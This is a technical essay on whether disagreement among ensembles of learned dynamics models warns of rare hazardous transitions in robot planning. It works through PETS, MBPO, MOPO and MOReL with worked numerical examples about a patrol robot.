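# Can ensemble disagreement in dynamics models detect rare hazardous transitions?

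## Learned dynamics models and the kinds of rare hazard they face

A dynamics model takes the current state of a machine and its surroundings, together with an action the machine could take, and predicts the next state or a probability distribution over possible next states. In model-based reinforcement learning, engineers train this model, usually a neural network, on recorded experience, and the machine chooses its actions by comparing the predicted results of different plans. This greatly reduces the amount of real trial and error needed. Model-free methods, by contrast, learn how to act without predicting next states. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) matched the performance of a strong model-free method on a simulated running task using an eighth of the data.

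A plan can look safe only because the dynamics model mispredicts one step. Such errors are most likely where the training data contain few examples, which is often where accidents happen. A common safeguard is to train several copies of the model and measure how much their predictions differ. The copies should disagree where the data are insufficient to determine the outcome, and the machine can treat that disagreement as a warning. It is much less clear whether this warning also comes before rare and dangerous events.

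In July 2017 a security robot fell into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office complex in Washington DC. *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself* (Keating, 2017) reported the manufacturer's explanation that the robot had skidded on a "loose brick surface" that its algorithm did not detect. The robot weighed 136 kilograms, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, so a similar skid towards a person could have injured them.

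Suppose a patrol robot of this kind plans with a learned dynamics model. It has driven many kilometres on firm paving but almost none on loose brick, and a possible short cut crosses loose brick at the water's edge. The model predicts that the robot will stay out of the water. Would the ensemble members disagree about the effect of the bricks before the robot reaches them?

### Planning with a learned model

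The *state* is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment: for the patrol robot, its position, heading and speed. An *action* is a command, such as a pair of wheel speeds. A *transition* is one step, from a state and an action to the state that results. In the notation of Chua and colleagues, a probabilistic dynamics model gives

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

the probability of each next state sₜ₊₁ given the current state sₜ and action aₜ. Nobody has the true version of this function. Engineers have a log of past transitions, and learning means fitting an approximation to the log.

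To look further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a *rollout*. Errors can build up along it because each prediction starts from the previous one. A planner uses rollouts to compare many candidate action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. In model predictive control, which Chua and colleagues use, the machine carries out only the first action of that sequence, then plans again from its new state.

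A *hazardous transition* is a step into a state that causes serious harm or makes it unavoidable. For the robot by the fountain, that step is the skid that sends it into the water, so a useful warning has to come before the skid.

Learned models are always somewhat wrong, because they approximate complicated physics from finite data. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the example of driving, where training data underrepresents hazards such as collisions, sudden braking and bad weather, which would be impractical or unethical to reproduce in the real world. Crash data is scarce partly because careful drivers rarely crash.

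### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a border that moves

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness in an outcome that remains, given the model's inputs, however much data there is. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

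Ensemble methods represent aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. A *probabilistic ensemble* is a set of separately trained networks, called *members*, that each output a mean and a variance for the next state. Each member's variance, its *predicted noise variance*, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The spread of the members' predictions for the same state and action, their *disagreement*, represents epistemic uncertainty.

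The words "given the model's inputs" matter in the definition because an outcome can be random given one set of inputs and predictable given another. Suppose a robot's route crosses a spot that is icy on some mornings, and the model's inputs are position, heading and speed. These inputs don't show whether the robot will grip or slide, so the model can at best predict the probability of a slide. A sensor that registers ice would remove most of this uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes of data that overlap when a learner has one feature and separate cleanly when it has two. They add that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so the extra feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty.

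Ground robots often can't directly sense the conditions that affect their motion. In *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025), the robot estimates its own motion but has no direct reading of friction or terrain type, so its model has to infer them as a hidden state. In *Context-Conditional Navigation with a Learning-Based Terrain- and Robot-Aware Dynamics Model* (2023), a simulated robot faced friction that varied from place to place, and its model made smaller errors when it could calibrate itself to the robot and look up the terrain. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) instead gives the network an extra random input to represent whatever the sensors miss, so the model treats the missing cause as noise.

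Network width, like missing inputs, can change whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trained networks of different widths and found that the uncertainty of the narrowest, with one or two hidden units, stayed above that of the process they were modelling. More data did not reduce the excess, so by the textbook test it was aleatoric, but wider networks removed it.

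Researchers disagree about how much this undermines the two terms. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they are used for more concepts than two terms can cover. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues defend the distinction as sound once someone specifies which of the data, the features and the class of models may change. "Epistemic" is also ambiguous. *Position* (2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, which make contradictory predictions with certainty. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement between models, as it does for ensembles, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain possible.

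For a fixed robot with fixed sensors, a hazard whose cause is missing from the inputs will look like noise once the data are plentiful. There is then no reason to expect the ensemble members to disagree about it.

### Four kinds of rare hazard

A hazard can be called "rare" in several situations that have little in common except that the log contains few accidents. A detector that works in one may be useless in another.

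The simplest case is the *unvisited region*. The robot has never been on the wooden jetty, and the log contains nothing about how its wheels behave there. This uncertainty is epistemic, but more data will remove it only if they carry information about the jetty, which more kilometres of paving do not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example with two places, where all the training data come from place 0 and the outcomes there are fair coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the outcome at place 1, and the data from place 0 carry no information about it. After a million observations at place 0, the uncertainty about place 1 is still exactly one bit, but a single observation at place 1 removes it. Young also considers the case where a small fraction of the data come from place 1, with slightly noisy outcomes. A log of n observations then helps very little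 unless that fraction is at least around 1/n.

An *unlucky outcome* is a low-probability result of a familiar state and action. For example, a robot brakes on the same wet slope every day, and each time its wheels have a one in a thousand chance of locking. The correct prediction is that probability, so perfect models would all agree on it. The log may contain no example of locked wheels even though the situation is familiar, since a thousand independent trials have about a 37% chance of including none.

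In a *small pocket*, the hazard is predictable but occupies very little space. For example, three bricks at one corner are loose, and the robot skids whenever it turns on them. The model can identify the spot from the robot's position. A good model could learn to predict the skid with enough examples, but the log has only two or three.

The number of examples a model needs depends on how abruptly the physics changes. Depeweg and colleagues tested their method, which uses a Bayesian neural network and not an ensemble, on a toy problem called the wet-chicken. An agent moves in a square area, and if it goes past one edge, it lands back at the opposite side. They collected 7,500 transitions by random exploration. The data were sparsest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another, beside the edge that sends the agent back. Learning this abrupt reset takes more data than learning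 the gentle bounce on the other side, so counting nearby examples would have identified the wrong corner as the most uncertain.

The fourth kind is *changed physics*. After training ends, the tyres wear down, the load gets heavier, or a floor that used to grip becomes slippery. The state and action can look ordinary even though the true transition no longer matches the one in the log. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the problem with a coin: a statistician can estimate its bias from many tosses and put a valid confidence interval around the estimate, but the interval no longer applies if someone then swaps the coin.

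The same physical hazard can fall under any of these headings, depending on the robot's sensors and log as much as on the hazard itself. If the robot has never been near the fountain, the loose bricks are in an unvisited region. If it passes them daily but its inputs cannot distinguish them from firm ones, a skid is an unlucky outcome. If its inputs include precise position and its log contains a few skids, the bricks form a small pocket. If the bricks worked loose last week, the physics has changed.

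### What it means to detect a hazard

A detector gives each transition a *score*, here the ensemble's disagreement, and raises an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. A *missed hazard* is a hazardous transition that scores below the threshold, and a *false alarm* is a harmless one that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms, and no threshold can separate the two groups if hazardous transitions score lower than harmless ones.

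Two summary measures do not require choosing a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two hazards score 5 and 2 and three harmless steps score 1, 3 and 4, the hazard scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Rank correlation* (ρ) measures how similarly two quantities order the same cases, from -1 to 1. Researchers often use it to compare disagreement with the size of the model's actual error.

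Both measures can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. If one step in 10,000 is hazardous, a detector that catches 90% of hazards and raises false alarms on only 1% of harmless steps will catch 90 hazards in a million steps and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Rank correlation can hide a worse failure. If a score ranks 9,999 transitions in perfect order of error but puts a 10,000th, which has the largest error, at the bottom, its ρ is still above 0.999.

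The definition of a positive case also matters. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot with a laser range finder in a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, and tested how well several scores identified collisions. Ensemble disagreement had an AUROC of 0.60, and its linear correlation with closeness to a collision was only about 0.11. A small network trained on records of past collisions reached 0.97. The shortest laser distance reached 1.00, as expected, since a collision roughly corresponds to a distance of zero.

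### Ignorance, probability of harm, and caution

Ensemble disagreement is meant to mark places where the model lacks knowledge, and the 0.60 does not prove that it failed to do so. A robot's model can lack data about a soft lawn where nothing bad could happen and have excellent data on a slope where one descent in twenty ends in the water. Estimating the probability of harm is a separate task that requires a description of which states are harmful, and disagreement about next states does not contain one.

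A predicted probability also doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from Kull and Flach, in which a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best guess from little data. In their coin example, the predicted probability of heads is one half whether the coin is certainly fair or every possible bias is equally likely. The difference matters for a robot because it can often stop, call a person, or move forward slowly and take a measurement, and those options are worth more when the uncertainty comes from ignorance than when it comes from chance. Bayesian statisticians have argued that the final probability is all someone needs if they are forced to act at once, which seems right for a robot that has none of these options.

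Even perfect estimates of a model's epistemic uncertainty would give incomplete protection because, as Alamri and colleagues point out, a model can be entirely certain of a wrong prediction. Whether the robot acts cautiously also depends on how the planner uses the uncertainty estimates. The planner in *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) penalises predicted noise but rewards epistemic uncertainty, to draw the robot towards places where it can learn by exploring. It applies a separate penalty to predicted violations of safety limits, whichever kind of uncertainty they come from.

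Wang tried a simpler method that penalised only disagreement. Collisions rose from 52 in 200 episodes (26%) with no penalty to 68 in 200 (34%) with the heaviest one. The difference is modest, so it is safer to conclude that the penalty did not help than that it reliably does harm. Wang attributes the result to the penalty pushing the robot towards predictable places, which were close to the hazards in narrow corridors with moving obstacles. Wang restricts the finding to settings where the sensors miss part of the state and costs jump abruptly, and notes that such penalties work better where the state is fully observable and the dynamics are smooth.

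## How PETS and MBPO compute disagreement and what they do with it

Wang added the penalty on disagreement to the basic method. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the algorithm from Chua and colleagues, has no such penalty. It trains an ensemble whose members can disagree, then chooses actions by average predicted reward. MBPO (model-based policy optimization), published a year later, uses the same kind of ensemble and also has no check on disagreement. Later methods introduced penalties and thresholds, though one of these methods, MOPO, does not measure disagreement.

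### How PETS trains its members

PETS first runs one trial of random actions and logs the transitions. It then trains five networks on the log, uses them to control the machine for another trial, adds the new transitions to the log and trains again.

The networks in an ensemble make different predictions because they start from different random weights and train on different data. The data differ because of *bootstrap resampling*. From a log of N transitions, the software draws N at random for each member, putting each one back before the next draw. Some transitions therefore appear several times in a member's data, and in a large log about 37% don't appear at all.

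Where the log has plenty of data, the transitions missing from a member's training set hardly matter, because many similar ones remain. Where data are thin, a member's prediction depends on which transitions it happened to receive and on its starting weights. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a wide gap in the middle of the data. Two members trained on these points agree near the data and tend to disagree far from them.

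The training loss for each member is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the member gives high probability to the next state that actually followed. For a single state variable with observed value y, predicted mean μ and predicted variance σ², the loss on one transition is, up to constants,

(y − μ)² / σ² + log σ².

The first term penalizes an error more when the member predicted a small variance. The second penalizes large variances regardless of the error, so a member can't minimize the loss by always predicting a huge one. For an error of a given size, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. Over many similar transitions, the predicted variance therefore settles near the average squared error, whether that error comes from real randomness or from a poor fit. The loss doesn't constrain the variance far from the data, so PETS limits it to the range found in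 training.

This loss does not train a single member's output to indicate where data is lacking. In PETS, epistemic uncertainty can be measured only by comparing the members' predictions.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose the software picks one of B members at random and draws the next state from that member's prediction. For one state variable, where member i predicts mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the result is

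total variance = (1/B) Σ σᵢ² + (1/B) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first term, the average predicted noise variance, is the aleatoric part. The second, the variance of the members' means, measures their disagreement and is the epistemic part.

Suppose five members predict how many centimetres the patrol robot will drift sideways when it brakes. On the wet slope it uses every day, all five predict a mean of 4 and a variance of 9. On the wooden jetty, which it has never visited, they predict means of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each with a variance of 1. For the slope, the variance of the means is 0, so the total variance is 9 + 0 = 9. For the jetty, the variance of the means is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16)/5 = 8, so the total is 1 + 8 = 9. The totals are equal even though the members disagree only on the jetty.

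### Particles and the two sampling schemes

This split covers only one step of a plan. To roll out the whole plan, PETS creates 20 *particles*, imagined copies of the machine that all start from its current state. At each step, every particle's next state is drawn from one member's prediction. Chua and colleagues describe two ways to choose that member. TS1 assigns each particle a new random member at every step, while TS∞ keeps the same member for each particle throughout the rollout.

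The difference matters when members make opposite errors. Suppose one of two members predicts a drift of 1 cm to the left at every step, the other predicts 1 cm to the right, and neither predicts any noise. After ten steps under TS∞, about half the particles are 10 cm to the left and the rest are 10 cm to the right. Under TS1, each particle moves left or right at random at each step, and the standard deviation of the final positions is only about 3 cm. This makes disagreement look like noise, because a single model that had correctly learned that gusts push the robot 1 cm either way would produce the same distribution of particles.

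With TS∞, PETS can group the particles by ensemble member. The average variance within the groups then represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the group means represents epistemic uncertainty. TS∞ also fits the assumption that the dynamics stay the same during a rollout, because each member is one estimate of the dynamics and each particle uses the same member throughout.

Twenty particles are few for this purpose. Splitting them equally among five members leaves four per group, and an average of four random draws is noisy. On the wet slope, where the members agree exactly and the noise variance is 9, the group averages after one step would still have a variance of 9/4, which could be mistaken for disagreement. An alarm would work better if it compared the members' predicted means directly or used many more particles.

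### How PETS chooses a plan

PETS searches for a good plan with the *cross-entropy method*. It draws a batch of candidate action sequences from a probability distribution, scores them, shifts the distribution towards the best ones and repeats. Chua and colleagues tested this search on a simulated running task, using the simulator itself instead of a learned model. Five rounds of 500 candidates found much better actions than 2,500 candidates drawn at random.

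The score of a candidate is its predicted reward, averaged over the P particles and added up over the steps of the plan:

score = Σₜ (1/P) Σₚ r(sₜᵖ, aₜ).

Here sₜᵖ is the state of particle p at step t. Neither part of the variance split appears in the formula, so disagreement triggers no warning and is not penalized directly. It can change the choice only by changing the average reward.

Suppose the short cut across the loose bricks earns 10 if the robot stays dry and −20 if it falls into the fountain, while a detour earns 3. Four members predict a safe crossing and one predicts a fall. With equal numbers of particles per member, the average for the short cut is (4 × 10 − 20)/5 = 4, so the robot takes it. If a fall earns −100 instead, the average drops to −12 and the robot takes the detour. The robot's caution depends on the size of the penalty for a fall and on at least one member predicting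 the fall. If the members disagree widely about where on the bricks the robot will stop, but all predict that it will stay dry, their disagreement may not affect the score.

Averaging predicted rewards across the ensemble can favour action sequences on which its members disagree. If one member wrongly predicts an unusually high reward, the average rises, and a planner that searches thousands of candidate sequences for the highest score is likely to find such errors.

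Uncertainty also makes the later actions in a long plan matter less to its average reward, because the particles spread out. The planner therefore "effectively ignores the unpredictable", as Chua and colleagues put it. They consider this an advantage because it makes the method less sensitive to a planning horizon that is too long. For safety, it has drawbacks as well as benefits, because the planner can ignore an unpredictable stretch of the route without avoiding it.

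Chua and colleagues suggest using epistemic uncertainty for exploration, but leave this to future work. They warn that an agent that can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty may keep returning to places that are merely noisy.

In the PETS experiments, probabilistic ensembles earned the most reward on three of four simulated tasks, ahead of single probabilistic networks and of ensembles without predicted variances. The method of passing uncertainty along the rollout made only a minor difference. Because the planner uses only average reward, these gains are evidence of better predictions and plans, but they don't show whether disagreement would have warned of a failure.

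### What MBPO does with its ensemble

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents MBPO, which uses a probabilistic ensemble to train a *policy*, a network that outputs an action for any state it receives. PETS instead plans afresh at every step. Most of the policy's training data are imaginary. For each real step the machine takes, the software picks 400 states from the log of real experience and starts a short rollout from each, with the current policy choosing the actions. A model-free learning algorithm then improves the policy on the imagined transitions.

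MBPO trains seven ensemble members and picks one at random for each imagined step, as in TS1. It samples the next state from that member's prediction, stores it, and trains the policy on it. It does not use the other six members' predictions for that step.

The MBPO paper by Janner and colleagues does not mention keeping only the best five of the seven ensemble members, though many descriptions of MBPO include this step. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) attributes selection by validation accuracy to MBPO and notes that other researchers adopted it although nobody had explained the reason for it. The paper introducing MOPO, a method built on MBPO, does state that MOPO trains seven members and keeps the five with the smallest errors on 1,000 held-out transitions. If one transition in 10,000 is hazardous, such a set has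 about a 90% chance of containing no hazard. In that case, selection depends only on accuracy on ordinary transitions, and a member that happened to learn the hazard is no more likely to be kept because of it.

MBPO never uses disagreement to decide whether to continue a rollout. Each rollout runs to a length that the researchers schedule in advance, even if the seven ensemble members' predictions conflict at every state. The scheduled length stays at one step on some tasks and rises from 1 to 15 steps during training on a simulated one-legged hopper.

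MBPO limits the build-up of model errors by keeping rollouts short and starting them from real states. Janner and colleagues found that one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit on the hopper task, while 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, the model's predicted rewards for a trained policy correlated closely with the real rewards.

Short rollouts are a weaker defence against a single badly predicted step. If the log contains a state just before the loose bricks, the model can predict in one step that the robot crosses them safely when it would really skid. MBPO's theory gives such steps no special weight because it averages the model's error over the states that the policy visits. The error at any one state is at most 1 on the scale it uses, so a hazard that accounts for one in 10,000 visits adds at most 0.0001 to the average.

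### Scores that later methods compute from the same outputs

In *offline* reinforcement learning, a policy is learned from a fixed log, with no chance to try actions in the real environment during training. If the policy exploits an error in the model, no new data will correct it. In 2020 two groups responded by making the simulated environment more pessimistic than the plain model, each using its own score.

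Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each imagined step:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a), where u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖.

Here Σᵢ contains the noise that member i predicts for all the state variables, the bars reduce it to one number, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Yu and colleagues describe u as the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. The members' means do not appear in u, so with the same variances, u would be the same whether the members predicted five different places for the robot or all predicted one.

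Yu and colleagues wanted a score that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and they acknowledge that their noise penalty has no theoretical guarantee. They also tried penalizing disagreement, measured as the largest distance between any member's mean and the average mean. The two penalties earned almost the same reward on two standard benchmark logs, but the noise penalty did better on two tasks that required the policy to leave the region covered by the log. A simulated cheetah that had to learn to jump using logged data of running earned 4,017 with the noise penalty and 3,577 with the disagreement penalty, although results with the disagreement penalty varied a lot between runs. It averaged −981 without any penalty.

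These rewards don't reliably show which score detects errors better. Yu and colleagues also tested a penalty equal to the model's true error, which they could get from the simulator. On the jumping task, the reward with this penalty was 3,819, slightly less than with the noise penalty, even though no detector could identify the errors more accurately.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, do use disagreement. Their score is the largest difference between the mean predictions of any two members:

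d(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖.

If d exceeds a threshold, MOReL classifies the state and action as unknown. The imagined rollout then moves permanently to an artificial state called HALT, which carries a large negative reward. MOReL is a detector in the sense that it applies a threshold to a score, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the canonical method of its type.

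The theory behind MOReL counts a state and action as known only if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be close to the truth, and agreement between ensemble members does not guarantee this. Lu and colleagues also report that the released code omits the HALT state described in the paper and calculates the threshold differently.

MOPO and MOReL also fail differently. In MOPO, a policy may take a risky step if the reward it leads to outweighs the penalty. Yu and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, because the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. In MOReL, a sufficiently harsh HALT reward prevents this trade-off, but a hazard whose score is just below the threshold receives no penalty.

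A third score, the *ensemble standard deviation*, is the square root of the total variance from the split above. Lu and colleagues take it from earlier work on ensembles and write the variance for N members as

(1/N) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄²,

which is the same quantity in a different arrangement. It rises with disagreement and with predicted noise, and does not show which of them caused the rise.

The wet slope and the jetty show how far apart the three scores can be:

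| Score | For one state variable | Wet slope | Jetty | Does it measure disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO: largest predicted noise | max σᵢ | 3 | 1 | No |
| MOReL: largest difference of means | max \|μᵢ − μⱼ\| | 0 | 8 | Yes, and nothing else |
| Ensemble standard deviation | √(total variance) | 3 | 3 | Yes, mixed with noise |

MOPO's score would steer a policy away from the familiar slope and towards the unknown jetty, while MOReL's would do the reverse. The ensemble standard deviation would be the same for both places. Real ensembles are usually less clear-cut than this invented example, and in tests by Lu and colleagues the three scores tracked the model's actual errors about equally well.

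Both MOPO and MOReL take a maximum, which tends to grow as the ensemble gets larger. If the members' predictions for one variable were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest gap between any two would average about 2.1 standard deviations with four members, the number MOReL uses, and 3.1 with ten. A threshold chosen for four members would therefore raise more alarms with ten, even though the predictions would be no more uncertain. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble standard deviation changed much less with the number of members.

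Researchers still use both methods for comparison. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, describe MOPO and MOReL with one formula, the reward minus λ times "some measure of model uncertainty". The formula captures their shared purpose, but only MOReL's measure depends on disagreement. The paper also tested how well models trained by each method could pick the best of six policies. On the hopper, MOReL's choice fell short of the best policy's reward by 0.51 and MOPO's by 8.50. On a simulated moon landing, MOReL's fell short by 21.06 and MOPO's by 1.45. The methods differ in more than their uncertainty measures, so these results don't settle which measure is better.

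Both methods apply their scores to imagined steps during policy training. The finished policy maps states to actions without using the ensemble. A patrol robot with such a policy would get no warning from disagreement when it reached the loose bricks, unless its engineers also ran the ensemble on board and let high disagreement stop the robot.

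## What happens to disagreement as a rare hazard is seen never, once and often

Suppose the engineers run the ensemble on board and stop the robot when disagreement is high. Whether this prevents an accident depends partly on how many such accidents are already in the log. The effect of that number is easiest to calculate when a familiar action occasionally goes wrong by chance.

The patrol robot makes the same turn at the top of a flight of steps every night. With probability 0.01, a wheel slips and the robot falls 10 units; otherwise it does not fall. The recorded drop also includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In this idealised example, each ensemble member fits this action exactly, so it predicts the mean and variance of the drops in its own resample of the log. Real networks fit less exactly and also draw on data from similar states.

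If the log contains n tries and a fraction f of them were falls, the variance of the recorded drops is 0.01 + 100f(1 − f). The 0.01 comes from the ordinary noise and the rest from the falls. The mean of n resampled drops varies with one nth of that variance, so

spread of the members' means ≈ √[(0.01 + 100f(1 − f)) / n].

### No falls in the log

The chance that 100 tries include no fall is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case f is 0 and the spread is 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so the members agree closely. They all wrongly predict a drop of about zero, give or take 0.1, which puts a 10-unit fall 100 standard deviations away.

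This log looks exactly like the log of a turn that can never cause a fall, so no score calculated from the log alone could tell them apart. But someone who already knew that falls were possible, and began by treating every fall probability as equally likely, could use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the probability of a fall as (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1%, after 100 safe turns.

An ensemble trained on resampled data has no such starting belief. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise resampling because it provides no uncertainty beyond what comes from the observed data. *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) makes the same point for learned dynamics models, but adds that random starting weights partly compensate. Osband and colleagues propose adding a fixed,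 random network to each member. This keeps the members' predictions apart where there is little data, which could help on the unvisited jetty. Training still brings the members into agreement where data exist, as they do for this turn, which the robot has made 100 times.

### One fall

The chance of exactly one fall in 100 tries is also about 37%. If that happens, each resample leaves the fall out with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, close to 1/e, so on average about two members in five predict as if it had never happened. The other members' resamples contain it at least once, and each copy adds 0.1 to the member's predicted mean. The spread rises to about 0.1, ten times its earlier value.

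The members differ even more in their predicted noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 for a member with no copy of the fall, 1.0 with one copy and 1.4 with two. A score that compares only the means does not measure this difference.

Resampling produces the whole effect. If every idealised member trained on the full log, they would all make identical predictions before and after the fall. Real members would still differ because they start from different weights, but they would not necessarily differ more at this turn than elsewhere.

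This warning comes only after the first accident, but it is still useful if that accident happened in a simulator or to another robot that shares its log. The warning is also weaker for rarer hazards, because one fall in n tries produces a spread of roughly 10/n. A hazard with a probability of 1 in 1,000 typically first appears after about 1,000 tries, when the spread would be only about 0.01. A harmless turn has at least that much spread after 100 tries, so a threshold high enough not to flag the harmless turn could easily miss the hazard.

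### A hundred falls

After 10,000 tries and 100 falls, f is still 0.01. The recorded drops have a standard deviation of 1, so the spread of the members' means is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, the same disagreement as before the first fall.

| | No falls | One fall | 100 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries in the log | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Spread of the members' means | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of predicted noise | 0.1 | 0.1 to 1.4 or more, depending on the member | 1.0 |

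An alarm set at 0.05 would switch on at the robot's first fall. It would switch off again after about 400 tries and about four falls, even though the steps would be no safer.

Predicted noise separates the known hazard from the unseen one. MOPO's penalty uses that noise, so it would be about ten times as large for the turn with 100 recorded falls as for the turn with none. MOReL's score uses only the predicted means, so it would be about the same for both.

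### Does a known hazard count as noise?

A safety engineer might object to treating 100 recorded falls as noise, because disagreement alone then makes the turn look as well understood as one that has never damaged the robot.

But if the slip is truly random, the turn *is* that well understood, because the members have learned how often the slip happens and more tries would barely change their predictions. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. With more tosses, beliefs about the coin's bias narrow around one half, while the results stay split between heads and tails. Disagreement is meant to measure the uncertainty in those beliefs, so it should shrink.

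Persistent disagreement could be dangerous in a robot that explores. The planner in *Mind the Uncertainty* adds a penalty for predicted noise and a bonus for disagreement about both the means and the variances. In the idealised example, with equal weights, the penalty and the bonus would each be about 1 after the first fall. They would nearly cancel, so together they would discourage the turn no more than they would a harmless one. After 100 falls, the bonus would be only about 0.1, while the penalty would still be 1. The example shows that a drop in disagreement can make a planner more careful, but it doesn't predict what this planner would do, because its weights are adjustable and it has a separate safety penalty.

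A better objection is that the slip may not be random. The wheel may slip only when there is dew on the top step, in which case calling the slip "noise" might discourage people from fitting a dew sensor.

That is a drawback of the label, but disagreement would not avoid it, because no member receives dew as an input. "Noise" is the correct classification for this robot with these sensors. The trouble comes from the shape of the distribution each member uses for the noise and from how the planner scores plans.

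### What a Gaussian does to the fall

Each member predicts the next state as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Chua and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as the randomness has a single peak. The turn's outcomes have two peaks, at 0 and 10, with almost nothing in between.

After 100 falls in 10,000 tries, every member predicts a mean drop of about 0.1 units with a standard deviation of about 1. A drop of more than 5 units is then 4.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the Gaussian gives it a probability of about 5 in 10 million. The true probability is 1 in 100, about 20,000 times higher. The Gaussian also gives a probability of about 14% that the robot will rise by more than one unit, which never happens. A bell curve is symmetric, so one wide enough to account for the falls is equally wide in the other direction.

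The ensemble's estimate of the chance of a drop beyond 5 units gets worse with more data. After a single fall in 100 tries, some members happen to have several copies of it and predict a much larger variance. Averaged over many members, the estimate would be about 1 in 2,000, which is still too low but far closer to the truth than the estimate after 100 falls.

How much this matters depends on how the engineers define the penalty for a fall. The Gaussian has the right mean and variance, so it gives the right average penalty if the penalty is proportional to the drop or to its square. But many serious accidents have a threshold. If the robot breaks whenever it drops more than 5 units and is otherwise unharmed, the model underestimates the expected penalty by a factor of about 20,000.

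A safety check can introduce the same error even when the model is good. To save computing time, *Mind the Uncertainty* fits a Gaussian to the particles at each step and uses it to calculate the probability of entering a forbidden region. With many particles from a perfect model of the turn, the Gaussian would again have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, giving a probability of 5 in 10 million. Counting the particles that fell would give about 1 in 100.

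The noise penalty in that method is less sensitive to the shape of the outcome distribution. One of the paper's test environments has three bridges over lava, and the shortest is exposed to strong random gusts that can push the agent off. A model that has seen the gusts should predict a large variance there, and the penalty would steer the agent to another bridge. But it would penalise harmless scatter of the same size just as heavily. A patch of gravel that shifts the robot by about one unit either way, and never more, has the same predicted noise as the turn at the top of the steps.

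Some models can represent outcomes with two peaks, such as Depeweg and colleagues' Bayesian network, which takes an extra random input. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses hidden variables to separate the possible outcomes, since their average may match none of them. But even a model that represents both outcomes can miss the hazard if it is scored on too few samples. If the chance of a fall is 1%, a perfect model with 20 particles, the number PETS uses, would show at least one fall in only 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of batches. In the other 82%, the turn would look completely safe. The robot would need about 300 particles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

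These errors cancel out on average, since a batch with one fall in 20 overstates the risk fivefold. But the planner picks plans with the highest scores, which favours those whose batches happened to show no fall. If 500 candidate plans all include the turn, about 410 of them will show no fall. Drawing more particles, or scoring all the candidates against the same random outcomes, would reduce this bias.

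### Random transitions in exploration research

The best evidence that disagreement fades on random outcomes comes from research on exploration, where researchers want it to fade. A common way to make an agent explore is to reward it for reaching states its model predicts badly. This method suffers from the *noisy-TV problem*, in which an agent that finds a screen full of static keeps watching because it can never learn to predict the static.

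Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, rewarded the agent for disagreement instead. They trained five models much as PETS does, except that each predicts a single next state without a variance. Given enough examples of a random transition, the models should all converge on the average outcome. Their disagreement then disappears, but the prediction error stays high because the average differs from each actual outcome.

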